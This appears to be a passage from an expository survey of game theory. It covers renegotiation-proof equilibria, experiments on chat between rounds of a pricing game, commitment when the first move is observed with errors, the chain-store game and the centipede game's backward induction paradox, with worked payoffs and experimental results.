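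But suppose the worse project cannot absorb more than 110. If the lender imposed it in the second-last round, he would have to shrink his loan and lose interest, so both sides would want to cancel the punishment. He therefore has no threat to use in the third-last round, and the safe loan falls back to 100. In earlier rounds, the loans alternate between 120 and 100.

An endless game has no last round to start from, so the definition has to compare parts of the same plan. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if nothing it prescribes after one history is better for both players than what it prescribes after another. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same condition. This condition rules out the punishment with L, since the plan gives both players 3 after one history and 1 after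 another. It allows the punishments with P and Q.

Cooperation can often meet this condition. Farrell and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets −1. The threat to defect forever hurts both players. Instead, the cheater can be punished by cooperating for one round while her victim defects, after which both go back to cooperating. The victim gets 3 in that round, so he doesn't want to skip it. The cheater gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so she is deterred if she values the next round at least one third as much as the present one. The threat to defect forever requires the same degree of patience, so in this game the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain.

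In other games, the chance to renegotiate eliminates all the gains from cooperation. In Farrell and Maskin's variant of stone-scissors-paper, a win gives 1, and a loss or a tie gives 0. Taking turns at winning would give each player an average of one half. But any pair of choices that keeps one player's payoff low gives the punisher no more than the punished player could get by cheating again, so no punishment rewards the person who carries it out. Players who can renegotiate can therefore sustain only the one-round equilibrium payoff of one third each. Farrell and Maskin also stated general conditions that guarantee a payoff is weakly renegotiation-proof. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to a step in the proof and repaired the proof with slightly more demanding conditions.

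The weak condition also allows plans that look foolish, such as playing L in every round whatever happens, which satisfies it because it prescribes the same thing after every history. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, which must also never leave both players worse off than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would. Some games have no such equilibrium, and they concede that the definition may be too strict, since the better alternative might not itself be credible. Bernheim and Ray's solution takes this into account. Roughly, players can keep their plan if switching to the better alternative would eventually lead them back to it, perhaps through several steps. A solution of this kind always exists.

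### Whether players could talk this way

These definitions all assume that two people who have just fallen out can find the better plan, agree on it, and forget the old one. Farrell and Maskin present this as a middle position on how much the past matters. If the past could not matter at all, no threat would work. Under subgame perfection, it can lead the players to an outcome they both dislike. In Farrell and Maskin's view, the past can determine which of two outcomes the players get when they disagree about which is better, but it cannot make them jointly turn down something better for both.

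Others have let the original agreement keep some of its force. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by De Marzo in which that agreement is a social norm, and any player can insist at any time on going back to it. In Asheim's version, this gives players a reason not to renegotiate at all, because if one agrees to cancel a punishment, the other can pretend to agree, cheat, and then call for a return to the norm. This deterrent requires a later round in which to return to the norm, so it does not help in the second round of a game played twice.

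In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan after each round, and later play can reward the other for refusing. The paper compares this to a bribe, where a person who refuses and exposes the offer may be rewarded and the person who made it punished. In the enlarged table, suppose the plan after cheating is still for both to play L, but if one player proposes R and the other refuses, they play the equilibrium that gives the proposer 0.5 and the refuser 4. The other player would refuse, since accepting gives only 3. Neither player therefore proposes anything, so even a punishment that hurts both can remain in place.

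The original table, with only L and R in round two, has no equilibrium that rewards a player for refusing to renegotiate. The renegotiation objection is strongest there, but it still depends on how people talk after one has cheated the other.

### Chat between the rounds

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this with 346 undergraduates. Pairs played a two-round pricing game in which each player chose a Low, Medium or High price in each round. In round one, each player earned 60 if both chose High, but a player who chose Medium against High earned 114 and left the other with −24. In round two, any matching pair of prices was an equilibrium, and the High equilibrium was best for both.

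| What happens | Round one | Round two | Cheater's or colluder's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play High twice | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| One cheats, then both play Low | 114 | 30 | 144 |
| One cheats, then both play Medium | 114 | 90 | 204 |
| One cheats, then both play High | 114 | 120 | 234 |

Only the harshest punishment deters cheating, and both players would rather cancel it. Participants played the game up to twenty times, with a new partner each time. They could not communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth, 86 per cent chose Low in round one. The groups then got different ways to communicate.

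| Communication from game 11 | Subjects | High prices in round one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Vanished |
| Set messages about round one | 68 | Rose, then almost vanished |
| Set messages that could include a threat | 74 | Rose, then fell to 12 per cent |
| Free chat before round one | 64 | Fell, then recovered to 72 per cent |
| Free chat before each round | 76 | Frequent throughout, with no decline |

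The last group cooperated more than the group that could chat only beforehand, the opposite of what the renegotiation objection implies. Cooper and Kühn report in their *Online Appendix* that the difference was not statistically significant in the first two games with chat but was significant in every later pair of games.

As the objection implies, the subjects did cancel punishments. When one player had broken an agreement to play High, at least one of the pair proposed High for round two in 89 per cent of the conversations, and both players then chose High in 64 per cent of the pairs where this was proposed. Cheated players still chose High 65 per cent of the time if they could chat between rounds and 45 per cent if they could not. If both players move together in round two, cheating is unprofitable only when Low follows at least 60 per cent of the time. Punishment was rarer than that in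 both groups, and cheating was profitable on average.

Cooper and Kühn think the chat deterred cheating because it let victims tell the cheaters off. Of the victims of one-sided cheating, 73 per cent did so, often rudely; one wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Scolding doesn't reduce the victim's payoff, and the pair can still play High afterwards.

The evidence that fear of a scolding kept people honest is indirect. The 56 subjects who never received one broke only 2 per cent of their agreements, but the experiment could not observe how they would have felt about being scolded. The other 20 broke 49 per cent, and they cheated slightly more often after a scolding. Cooper and Kühn infer that most people dread reproach and a minority do not care. But because they sorted people by whether anyone had scolded them, the unscolded group was bound to look honest, and an ordinary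 dislike of breaking one's word would produce much the same figures. They also warn that the mix may differ in companies, where managers might not think it shameful to break a price agreement.

Threats mattered most when players could chat only beforehand. An explicit threat to play Low lowered the recipient's chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. In the group with set messages, 90 per cent of the explicit threats were to play Medium, a punishment that still left cheating more profitable than cooperating.

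Prewritten messages also leave no room for insults. When Cooper and Kühn let players send one between the rounds, cooperation neither rose nor fell. The results in Andersson and Wengström's *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2012) are closer to what the objection implies. In their multi-stage games, messages before play increased cooperation, but significantly less when players could communicate again during the game.

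## A first move that is observed with errors

An incumbent's bond deters an entrant only if she can see it. In the games so far, the second mover has seen the first move exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if he sees it with a small chance of error. In Bagwell's example the leader chooses S or C, and then the follower does. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

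| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader. The leader gets 1 more from playing C than from playing S, whatever the follower does, and she gets 2 more when he plays S than when he plays C. If they move at the same time, she therefore plays C, he expects this and plays C too, and each gets 4. If she moves first and he sees her move, she can play S, knowing that he will match whatever she plays. She then gets 5, so moving first is worth 1 to her.

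### Why the follower ignores a contrary signal

Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is wrong one time in ten. If he acts as if the signal is correct, she should still play S, because her expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8 from S and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 from C.

But a follower who is sure that she plays S has no reason to obey a signal of C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she played S, given this signal, is

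(1 × 0.1) ÷ (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) = 1

If the follower expects the leader to play S for certain, he treats a signal of C as an error and plays S, which gives him a payoff of 2 instead of 1. His best plan is therefore to play S whatever he sees. The leader then does better with C, which gives her 6 instead of 5, so no equilibrium has her playing S for certain.

If the follower is sure that she plays C, he ignores a signal of S and always plays C. She then gets 4 from C and 3 from S, so she plays C. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and the result is the same as if they had moved simultaneously. The argument works for any error rate above zero, as long as either signal can follow either move.

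With an error rate of 1 per cent, the follower gains only 0.01 on average by ignoring the signal when the leader plays S, yet his unwillingness to give up that gain lowers her payoff by a whole unit.

He is right to ignore the signal only because he was certain beforehand. Suppose instead that he initially thinks she plays C with probability q, and that the signal is wrong with probability ε. A signal of C comes from a real C with probability q(1 − ε) and from a misread S with probability (1 − q)ε. Since a mismatch in either direction loses him 1, he should act on whichever is more likely. He should therefore follow a signal of C only if q is greater than ε.

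### Equilibria in which the leader randomises

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. The leader can keep the follower attentive by sometimes playing C.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, suppose that she plays S with probability 0.9. After a signal of S, he is almost certain that she played it (0.81 against 0.01), so he plays S. A signal of C is equally likely to come from a real C (0.1 × 0.9) or a misread S (0.9 × 0.1), so he is indifferent and can randomise. Let y be the probability that he then plays S. She will randomise only if both moves pay her the same:

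- S pays 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (3 + 2y) = 4.8 + 0.2y
- C pays 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4 + 2y) = 4.2 + 1.8y

These are equal when y = 0.375, and she then gets 4.875. There is also an equilibrium in which she plays S only one time in ten.

| Equilibrium at a 10% error rate | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal S | Follower plays S after signal C | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
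| No randomising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Mostly S | 0.9 | 1 | 0.375 | 4.875 | 2.1 |
| Mostly C | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0 | 4.125 | 3.7 |

With error rate ε, the leader in the second equilibrium plays S with probability 1 − ε and gets 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). At 1 per cent that is 4.99, so she keeps almost all of her advantage. Turocy computed the equilibria for a range of error rates and found that this one exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four. When it is right exactly three times in four, y falls to zero, so the follower always obeys the signal, which is only just enough to make S worthwhile for the leader.

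### Choosing between the equilibria

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combine John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection with a later one by Harsanyi alone, and the combination picks the equilibrium in which play is mostly S. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show more generally that, except for special coincidences in the payoffs, small errors leave an equilibrium close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game with exact observation.

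The case for (C, C) is that it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by departing from it alone. In the equilibrium with mostly S, the leader could play S every time, or the follower could always obey the signal, without losing anything. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call van Damme and Hurkens's principle "unusual" because it rejects a strict equilibrium in favour of one that is not. But strictness counts for less here, because the follower's loss from obeying the signal shrinks to zero as the error rate does.

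Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, instead studied where large groups of leaders and followers end up if they adjust their choices over time. When choices with higher payoffs spread gradually, groups that start close enough to (C, C) settle there, and the range of such starting points does not vanish as errors become rarer. In models where players imitate or best-reply and occasionally change at random, (C, C) prevails in the long run if each side has more than 1/ε players, or more than 100 at an error rate of 1 per cent. A single player's random change can start a move away from any equilibrium except (C, C).

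Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag studied clearly favours the leader. In it, players always switch to the best reply to the exact mix of choices on the other side. Oechssler and Schlag consider this a strong and somewhat unrealistic assumption about what players know.

### Slips, blanks and fees

Bagwell's result also requires the follower to be certain of the leader's move before he gets any signal. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think this is almost never true outside theory, because people have some doubt about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

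A tremble creates enough doubt for the follower to act on the signal if it is more likely than a misread signal. Suppose that a leader who means to play S slips and plays C 5 per cent of the time, and that the signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time. After a signal of C, the probability that she really played S is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16 per cent. The follower should therefore act on the signal, and since he does, she should aim for S. Neither player has to randomise. Oechssler and Schlag credit Brigitte Adolph with the finding that such mistakes restore commitment. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Giovanni Maggi showed that private information can do the same. If the leader knows something about her own payoffs that the follower doesn't, small errors can leave the outcome close to that of exact observation. The signal is useful because the follower can predict what each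 kind of leader would do but doesn't know which kind he faces.

A signal that sometimes fails to arrive does much less harm than one that is sometimes wrong. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a game in which the follower either sees the leader's move exactly or sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. With Bagwell's payoffs, suppose that the follower sees the move with probability p and plays S if he sees nothing. Playing S brings the leader 5, and C brings her 4p + 6(1 − p), so she prefers S whenever p is above one half. She therefore still prefers S when there is a 40 per cent chance that the follower sees nothing, because a follower who does see C knows that she played it.

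Felix Várdy studied a third kind of imperfection, in which the follower can see the leader's move exactly but has to pay a small fee. If he is already sure what she did, he won't pay, so she plays C as if he could not look. There is again also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. With Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.1, the leader plays S with probability 0.9, and the follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays S. He gets 2.1 whether or not he looks. She gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C, because he catches her half the time, so she does as well as she would if looking were free.

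The leader may lose this protection if she has a continuous range of options instead of two. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard models of competing firms, payoffs are the same as if the leader's move were unobservable when the follower must pay even a small fee to observe it. They also find that commitment regains its value if players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Commitment may also keep its value with fully rational players under other assumptions about what they observe. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the leader earns more than she would under exact observation. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) gives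 a condition under which a firm that moves first keeps an advantage when its rival observes its output with errors.

### What players do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a version of Bagwell's game for money. The payoffs differ from Bagwell's but lead to the same equilibrium probabilities. Each leader wrote her move on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong move on the outside. The follower wrote down his own move before opening the envelope. Players kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

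| Error rate | Leaders | Rounds | Played S in first round | Played S in last round | Average for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 15 | 14 | 77% |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 13 | 19 | 83% |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 51% |
| 10% | 11 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 71% |

In the first round, the 10 per cent error rate cut the number of leaders choosing S by more than half, as Bagwell's argument would suggest. With experience, most leaders came back to S. With an error rate of 1 per cent, nearly all leaders chose S by the end, more than in the game without errors. Huck and Müller thought some players in the error-free game had become bored and were trying something different.

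The leaders had good reason to choose S, because the followers mostly acted on the signal. In the games with errors, followers who saw the signal S chose C only 16 times in more than 200. This rules out (C, C) as a description of experienced play. Huck and Müller conclude that players may have learned the equilibrium with mostly S, since the leaders' choices in the last round are statistically compatible with it.

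The followers' responses to a signal of C fit that equilibrium less well. At an error rate of 10 per cent, they would play S 37.5 per cent of the time in equilibrium, but in the two sessions with that rate they did so 10 times in 84, or 12 per cent. Huck and Müller could not reject the predicted figure in the last round, when few followers received this signal.

Obeying the signal was the followers' best choice. It would have been a mistake only if fewer than one leader in ten had played C. In each of the last three rounds of the ten-round session, the same two of the eleven leaders chose C. They said afterwards that C seemed less risky. With 9 leaders in 11 playing S, a signal of C was correct two times in three. A few stubborn or cautious people were enough to make the signal informative, which supports Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's point about certainty.

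Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also review later experiments. Morgan and Várdy charged followers a fee to observe the leader's move, and found that leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low but lost it when the fee was high. Güth, Müller and Spiegel tested signals that sometimes fail to arrive. Leaders did better when the follower was more likely to see their move, roughly as the theory predicts.

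### Back to the chain store

Adolph and Wolfstetter apply Bagwell's argument to Selten's chain store. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a small chance that the owner prefers fighting keeps most entrants out. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that such an owner might have committed himself to fight, for example by building capacity. Adolph and Wolfstetter ask whether a rational owner would make that commitment.

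In the model, there is a small chance that the owner can bind himself to a plan for every town. Entrants see a signal of the plan that is almost always right, and they see exactly what he did in earlier towns. An owner who can't bind himself can announce any plan he likes, but he decides afresh in each town.

Suppose that the binding plan includes some fights, the last of them in town fifteen of twenty. The contradiction comes in steps:

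1. After town fifteen, neither kind of owner fights, so all the later entrants come in whatever has happened.
2. An ordinary owner therefore has nothing to gain by fighting in town fifteen, and he accommodates.
3. The bound owner has nothing to gain from that fight either unless it keeps the fifteenth entrant out, so she must stay out if he has followed the plan until then.
4. To keep her out, an ordinary owner will copy the plan in the first fourteen towns.
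5. Since both kinds have behaved identically, she has learned nothing, and she still thinks that the owner is probably ordinary. She enters, which contradicts step 3.

The plan can't include a last fight, so it includes no fights at all. The signal doesn't help, because the entrants are already sure which plan a bound owner would choose and treat any other signal as an error. They also can't use it to learn which kind of owner they face, since an ordinary owner can announce the same plan just as easily. Every entrant comes in and the owner never fights, as in Selten's original game.

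The result depends on why the owner is tough. An owner who enjoys price wars will fight whether or not anyone can see his plan, so Kreps and Wilson's argument still applies to him. An owner who chooses to be tough does so only to influence entrants, and here they would not notice if he left out the last fight.

Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out commitments to random plans, and they acknowledge that allowing such commitments might restore an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value, as it does in Bagwell's game. They also assume that entrants who see any departure from the bound owner's plan conclude that he is ordinary, so their analysis does not allow for slips.

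## An opening move that backward induction rules out: the centipede game

A follower who is sure of the leader's move can dismiss a contrary signal as a misreading, but he can't dismiss a move he sees directly, even if his reasoning had ruled it out. Game theorists have argued about such ruled-out moves mostly through the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in the same paper as his reply to Selten. Ken Binmore named the game after a version with a hundred moves.

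Two players take turns to decide about a growing pile of money. At each turn, a player can take, which ends the game and gives that player the larger share, or pass, which leaves the next decision to the other player. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first experiment on it. Their four-move version has these payoffs in dollars:

| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
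|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second mover takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First mover takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second mover takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Every pass doubles the pile. At move 4, the second mover gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. Expecting this, the first mover takes at move 3, because he gets $1.60 by taking and only $0.80 by passing. For the same reason, the second mover takes at move 2 to get $0.80 instead of $0.40, and the first mover takes at move 1 to get $0.40 instead of $0.20. Under backward induction, the game therefore ends at move 1 and the players share $0.50, although the pile could have grown to $8.

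In every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, the first mover takes at move 1, so all the equilibria have the same outcome, unlike those of Selten's market-entry game. A second mover who gets a turn therefore knows that the first mover is not following any of these equilibria.

### After the first mover passes

The second mover had planned to take at move 2 because he expected the first mover to take at move 3. He used the same reasoning to predict that she would take at move 1, but she has just passed.

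Let p be the probability that she will pass again at move 3. Taking now gives him 0.80. If he passes and means to take at move 4, he gets 3.20 when she passes again and 0.40 when she doesn't, so he should pass if

3.20p + 0.40(1 − p) > 0.80

This holds when p is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The threshold is the same for the first mover at moves 1 and 3. Compared with taking, passing halves a player's payoff if the other player takes next. It quadruples the payoff if the other player passes and then either the first player takes or the game ends after move 4.

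He might well think that someone who has passed once has at least a one-in-seven chance of passing again. If she expects him to think so, she should pass at move 1 and, if he passes too, take 1.60 at move 3. But if he suspects this plan, he has no reason to expect a second pass and should take. Whether he should revise his plan depends on why she passed, which he can't infer from the payoffs.

Theorists call this the backward induction paradox. In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) describe how a player who sees a departure from backward induction may expect another and depart too, which can make the original departure worthwhile.

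### The dispute over common knowledge of rationality

Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, sets out the standard objection to backward induction. Backward induction requires players to expect everyone to act rationally at every point the game could reach, and to expect everyone to keep this confidence even at points that only irrational play could reach. Both expectations seem unreasonable, since a long run of irrational play by one person may undermine the other's confidence in him.

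Rosenthal started from a similar doubt. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and letting a sensible, anonymous stranger decide what they both got. The stranger could give both of them nothing, or give the other person a million dollars and himself one dollar. A self-interested stranger would choose the second option to get his dollar, yet the people Rosenthal asked would always settle for a sure sum of less than a million. He concludes that people don't fully rely on others' rationality when the stakes are high. Others may make a mistake, decide that a full analysis isn't worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational.

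Rosenthal applies his remedy for the chain store to a longer centipede game. Suppose a player chooses the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference between their values. At the last move, taking is worth 11 and passing 10, so the player takes with probability 0.9. One move earlier, taking is worth 8 to the other player and passing is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, so the probability of taking is 0.78. One move before that, it is about 0.64. The probability of passing keeps rising at earlier moves, and it reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first move. Rosenthal recognises that the factor 0.4 is arbitrary, but doubts about later play can compound with other values too.

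Rosenthal offers no rule for what the second mover should forecast after a surprising pass. He calls it hopeless to say anything sensible about the second mover's decision at that point without information that isn't in the game tree.

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore makes the objection from the first mover's side. A rational player takes at move 1 because of what she thinks would happen if she passed. If passing is irrational, the second mover would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when he plans his reply. Any adequate model of a player therefore has to allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour.

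Binmore also thinks theorists have been too quick to dismiss an equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. In it, the first mover always takes at move 1, but the second mover would pass at move 2 just often enough to make her indifferent. With McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs, he would pass with probability 1/7. She then gets 0.40 on average whether she takes at once or passes and takes at move 3, so a pass at move 1 would not show that she had made a mistake.

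*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) summarises a related argument by Philip Reny. Even if everyone believes at the start that everyone maximises expected payoff, and that everyone believes this, and so on, this common belief cannot survive a pass at move 1. Later play then need not follow backward induction, so passing can be perfectly rational. Asheim and Brunnschweiler describe a similar argument by Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden about a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, in which a player might cooperate early to signal willingness to keep cooperating, and the other might respond in kind for a while.

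Robert Aumann defends backward induction. In 1995 he proved that it gives the outcome of the game if the players have common knowledge that each would choose rationally at every move, including moves they know play will not reach. Much of the criticism concerned those unreached moves, so Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that, in this game, common knowledge of rationality at the moves play reaches is enough.

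The proof is about the last move that play could reach under this assumption. If that were move 3, the second mover would know at move 2 that passing gives him 0.40, because the game would end at the next move. He would take 0.80 instead, so play could not reach move 3. If it were move 4, the second mover would take there, and the first mover, knowing this, would have taken at move 3. The same reasoning rules out move 2, so the last move that play can reach is move 1. The proof does not cover what anybody would do after an impossible move.

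This argument is sound for players who have common knowledge of rationality, where Aumann defines knowledge as absolute certainty, which is stronger than assigning probability 1. Such players never pass, so the theorem does not cover what a second mover should do after seeing a pass. He can conclude that common knowledge of rationality was missing, but the first mover may be irrational, or she may be rational and doubt that he is. Binmore points out that Aumann disclaims any conclusion about moves off the path, and objects that nobody can judge whether taking is rational without some view of what would happen after a pass.

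The philosopher Robert Stalnaker traced the difficulty to how beliefs change. Believing that a person will act rationally does not determine what one would expect of her later choices after learning that she had acted irrationally. In his 1995 proof, Aumann judged each choice by what the player knew at the start, so the proof does not describe how the player would revise his beliefs after a surprising move. In a model that includes revision, players can be rational, and can all believe that they are, and still not make the moves that backward induction predicts.

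Others have looked for an assumption that would restore the backward induction result. Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper propose common knowledge of a stable belief in rationality, meaning a belief that nothing the players learn during play would overturn. Their notion of rationality concerns only choices still to come, so the second mover can admit that the first mover acted irrationally at move 1 and still believe that she will act rationally from now on. Geir Asheim (2002) assumes that players believe in each other's rationality separately in every subgame, including the one that begins after a surprising pass.

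Both repairs recover backward induction, but they assume the confidence that the critics doubt. A player can consistently hold such a belief, but rationality doesn't require it. In a hundred-move game, a player who had watched his opponent pass forty times and still expected her to take on her next move would be like the chain-store entrant who learns nothing from ten price wars.

### Independent trembles

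Selten's 1975 definition of perfect equilibrium supplies such a belief by treating the surprise as an accident. Every player has a small chance of trembling at every move, and the trembles are independent. Asheim and Brunnschweiler explain that Selten makes them independent by treating a player's moves as the choices of separate agents who share the same payoffs. A tremble by the agent at move 1 is then no evidence about the agent at move 3.

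Two populations of first movers show how much depends on this. In one, everyone means to take but slips 3 per cent of the time, independently at each move. In the other, 2 per cent of people always pass, and the rest mean to take but slip 1 per cent of the time. In both, the probability of a pass at move 1 is 3 per cent, to the nearest tenth of a per cent.

In the population with independent slips, the probability of another pass is still 3 per cent, so the second mover expects 0.03 × 3.20 + 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.48 from passing and should take his 0.80. In the mixed population, Bayes' rule gives the probability that he faces a habitual passer as

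0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67

Passing is then worth about 2.29 to him. It would be the better choice even if only two players in a thousand passed habitually, because trembles are rare too. Trembles need not be independent across moves or players, and a pass may be a deliberate invitation rather than a tremble.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler use separate agents to show when the paradox can arise. They compare a three-move centipede game between two players with a version in which a third person, who has the same payoffs as the first mover, makes the last move. In that version, the second mover can no longer infer anything about the last move from the first move, provided he regards the two people's choices as independent. Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove that backward induction follows in any game of this kind where each player moves only once, if rationality, caution and independent beliefs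 are common belief. A cautious player treats none of the others' plans as impossible, though he may give some of them zero probability. The proof also excludes certain ties in the payoffs. If someone moves twice, other outcomes can also be consistent with these assumptions.

So the second mover has the strongest case for revising when the player who surprised him will move again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler know of no experiment that compares the two versions. But they cite work by Martin Dufwenberg and Matt Van Essen in which people departed from backward induction even though each moved only once, and interpret it as evidence against common belief in rationality.

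Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, tested whether people treat past errors as informative, using a game in which generosity plays no part. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a set of thirteen, and whoever removes the last one loses. The second player can always win by removing enough items each turn to make the total for that round four. Before the game, each player chooses whether to go first or second, and the computer carries out one of the two choices at random. A player earns 200 points for winning from the second position, 500 for winning from the first, and 50 for losing. Going first is therefore a gamble on the opponent's mistakes, worthwhile for someone who maximises average points if the probability of a mistake is above one third.

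Rampal let 48 people practise for eight rounds and then mixed them with 54 beginners. Before each game, the practised players saw how their opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer that played perfectly but that anyone who understood the game could beat. They were significantly more likely to choose to go first if the opponent had lost to the computer.

This is evidence that experienced players do not regard errors as independent trembles, and their opponents' later play gives some support to that view. When the practised players went first, their opponents' mistakes gave them a winning position 27 times, and 22 of those mistakes came from opponents who had lost to the computer. The count exaggerates the link between losing to the computer and making mistakes later, because the practised players chose to go first more often against opponents who had lost.

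In an earlier experiment with nine items, Rampal told practised players whether they faced a beginner. Gambling on a beginner's mistake earned more points than playing safe in the first two rounds (216 to 194), but fewer after that, as the beginners learned.

The mistakes also became rarer as the box emptied. Rampal explains this by limited foresight, meaning that people can look only a few moves ahead. In the centipede game, limited foresight makes a pass weaker evidence about later choices. A first mover who passes at move 1 because she can't follow the argument through all four moves may follow it easily at move 3, when she has to consider only one more. Her mistake would then show that her foresight is limited, but it would be a poor guide to her next choice.

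### Passing in the laboratory

McKelvey and Palfrey's first movers seldom took at once, and Levitt and colleagues put the share who did at about 5 per cent. McKelvey and Palfrey explain this by supposing that players see a small chance of meeting an altruist. In their model, selfish players randomise between taking and passing in the early rounds, and taking becomes more likely as the pile grows.

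The four-move game shows how a small doubt can do this. Suppose that one player in twenty is an altruist who always passes, and that everyone knows this proportion. In equilibrium:

1. At move 4, a selfish second mover takes. At move 3, a selfish first mover is indifferent only if the chance that she faces an altruist is exactly 1/7.
2. A pass at move 2 raises her estimate from 0.05 to 1/7 if second movers pass there 0.05 × 7 = 35 per cent of the time, counting altruists and selfish players together.
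3. Since 35 per cent is above 1/7, every first mover passes at move 1. Passing is worth 0.35 × 1.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.69 to a selfish one, compared with 0.40 for taking.
4. Selfish second movers are willing to randomise at move 2 because first movers pass at move 3 exactly one time in seven.

The probability of taking is zero at move 1, 65 per cent at move 2, and 86 per cent at moves 3 and 4. Selfish players imitate a rare type, the altruists, as in Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game. Every first mover passes as long as the share of altruists is above 1/49, or about 2 per cent, so the second mover is not surprised and has nothing to revise.

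This model assumes that selfish players do a good deal of calculation. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, also lists the simpler possibility that subjects make errors, as when they experiment or press the wrong key. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports ten-round sessions in which play unravelled towards immediate taking somewhat faster.

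In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) tested how a pass affects the second mover's beliefs. In the experiment, 120 students played a three-move game for 15 rounds, half of the students with a total payoff that grew and half with a constant one. Second movers stated their beliefs before play, and again if they learned that the first mover had passed. After a pass, they were seldom certain both that the first mover was rational and that she thought them rational. Binmore and Reny would expect this, but the test was strict, because it counted even someone who was 95 per cent sure as having lost confidence.

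Such certainty after a pass was rarer still in the game with a constant total, though the difference was only marginally significant. This is probably because passing in that game creates no shared gain, so a wish to enlarge the pile can't explain the pass. Before play, however, second movers in that game were more inclined to believe the first mover was rational, and became more so with practice.

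In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players, including every Grandmaster, took at move 1. They attribute this to the players' rationality and to the players' assessment of their opponents' rationality. Levitt and colleagues report that chess players took at move 1 less often when Palacios-Huerta and Volij matched them with students.

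Levitt and colleagues then ran a six-move version with 206 chess players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9 per cent of the games ended at move 1, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first took at that move. The same chess players also played a race in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who keeps bringing the total to a multiple of ten is sure to win. Nearly 60 per cent solved this game, and none of the perfect solvers took at move 1 in the centipede game.

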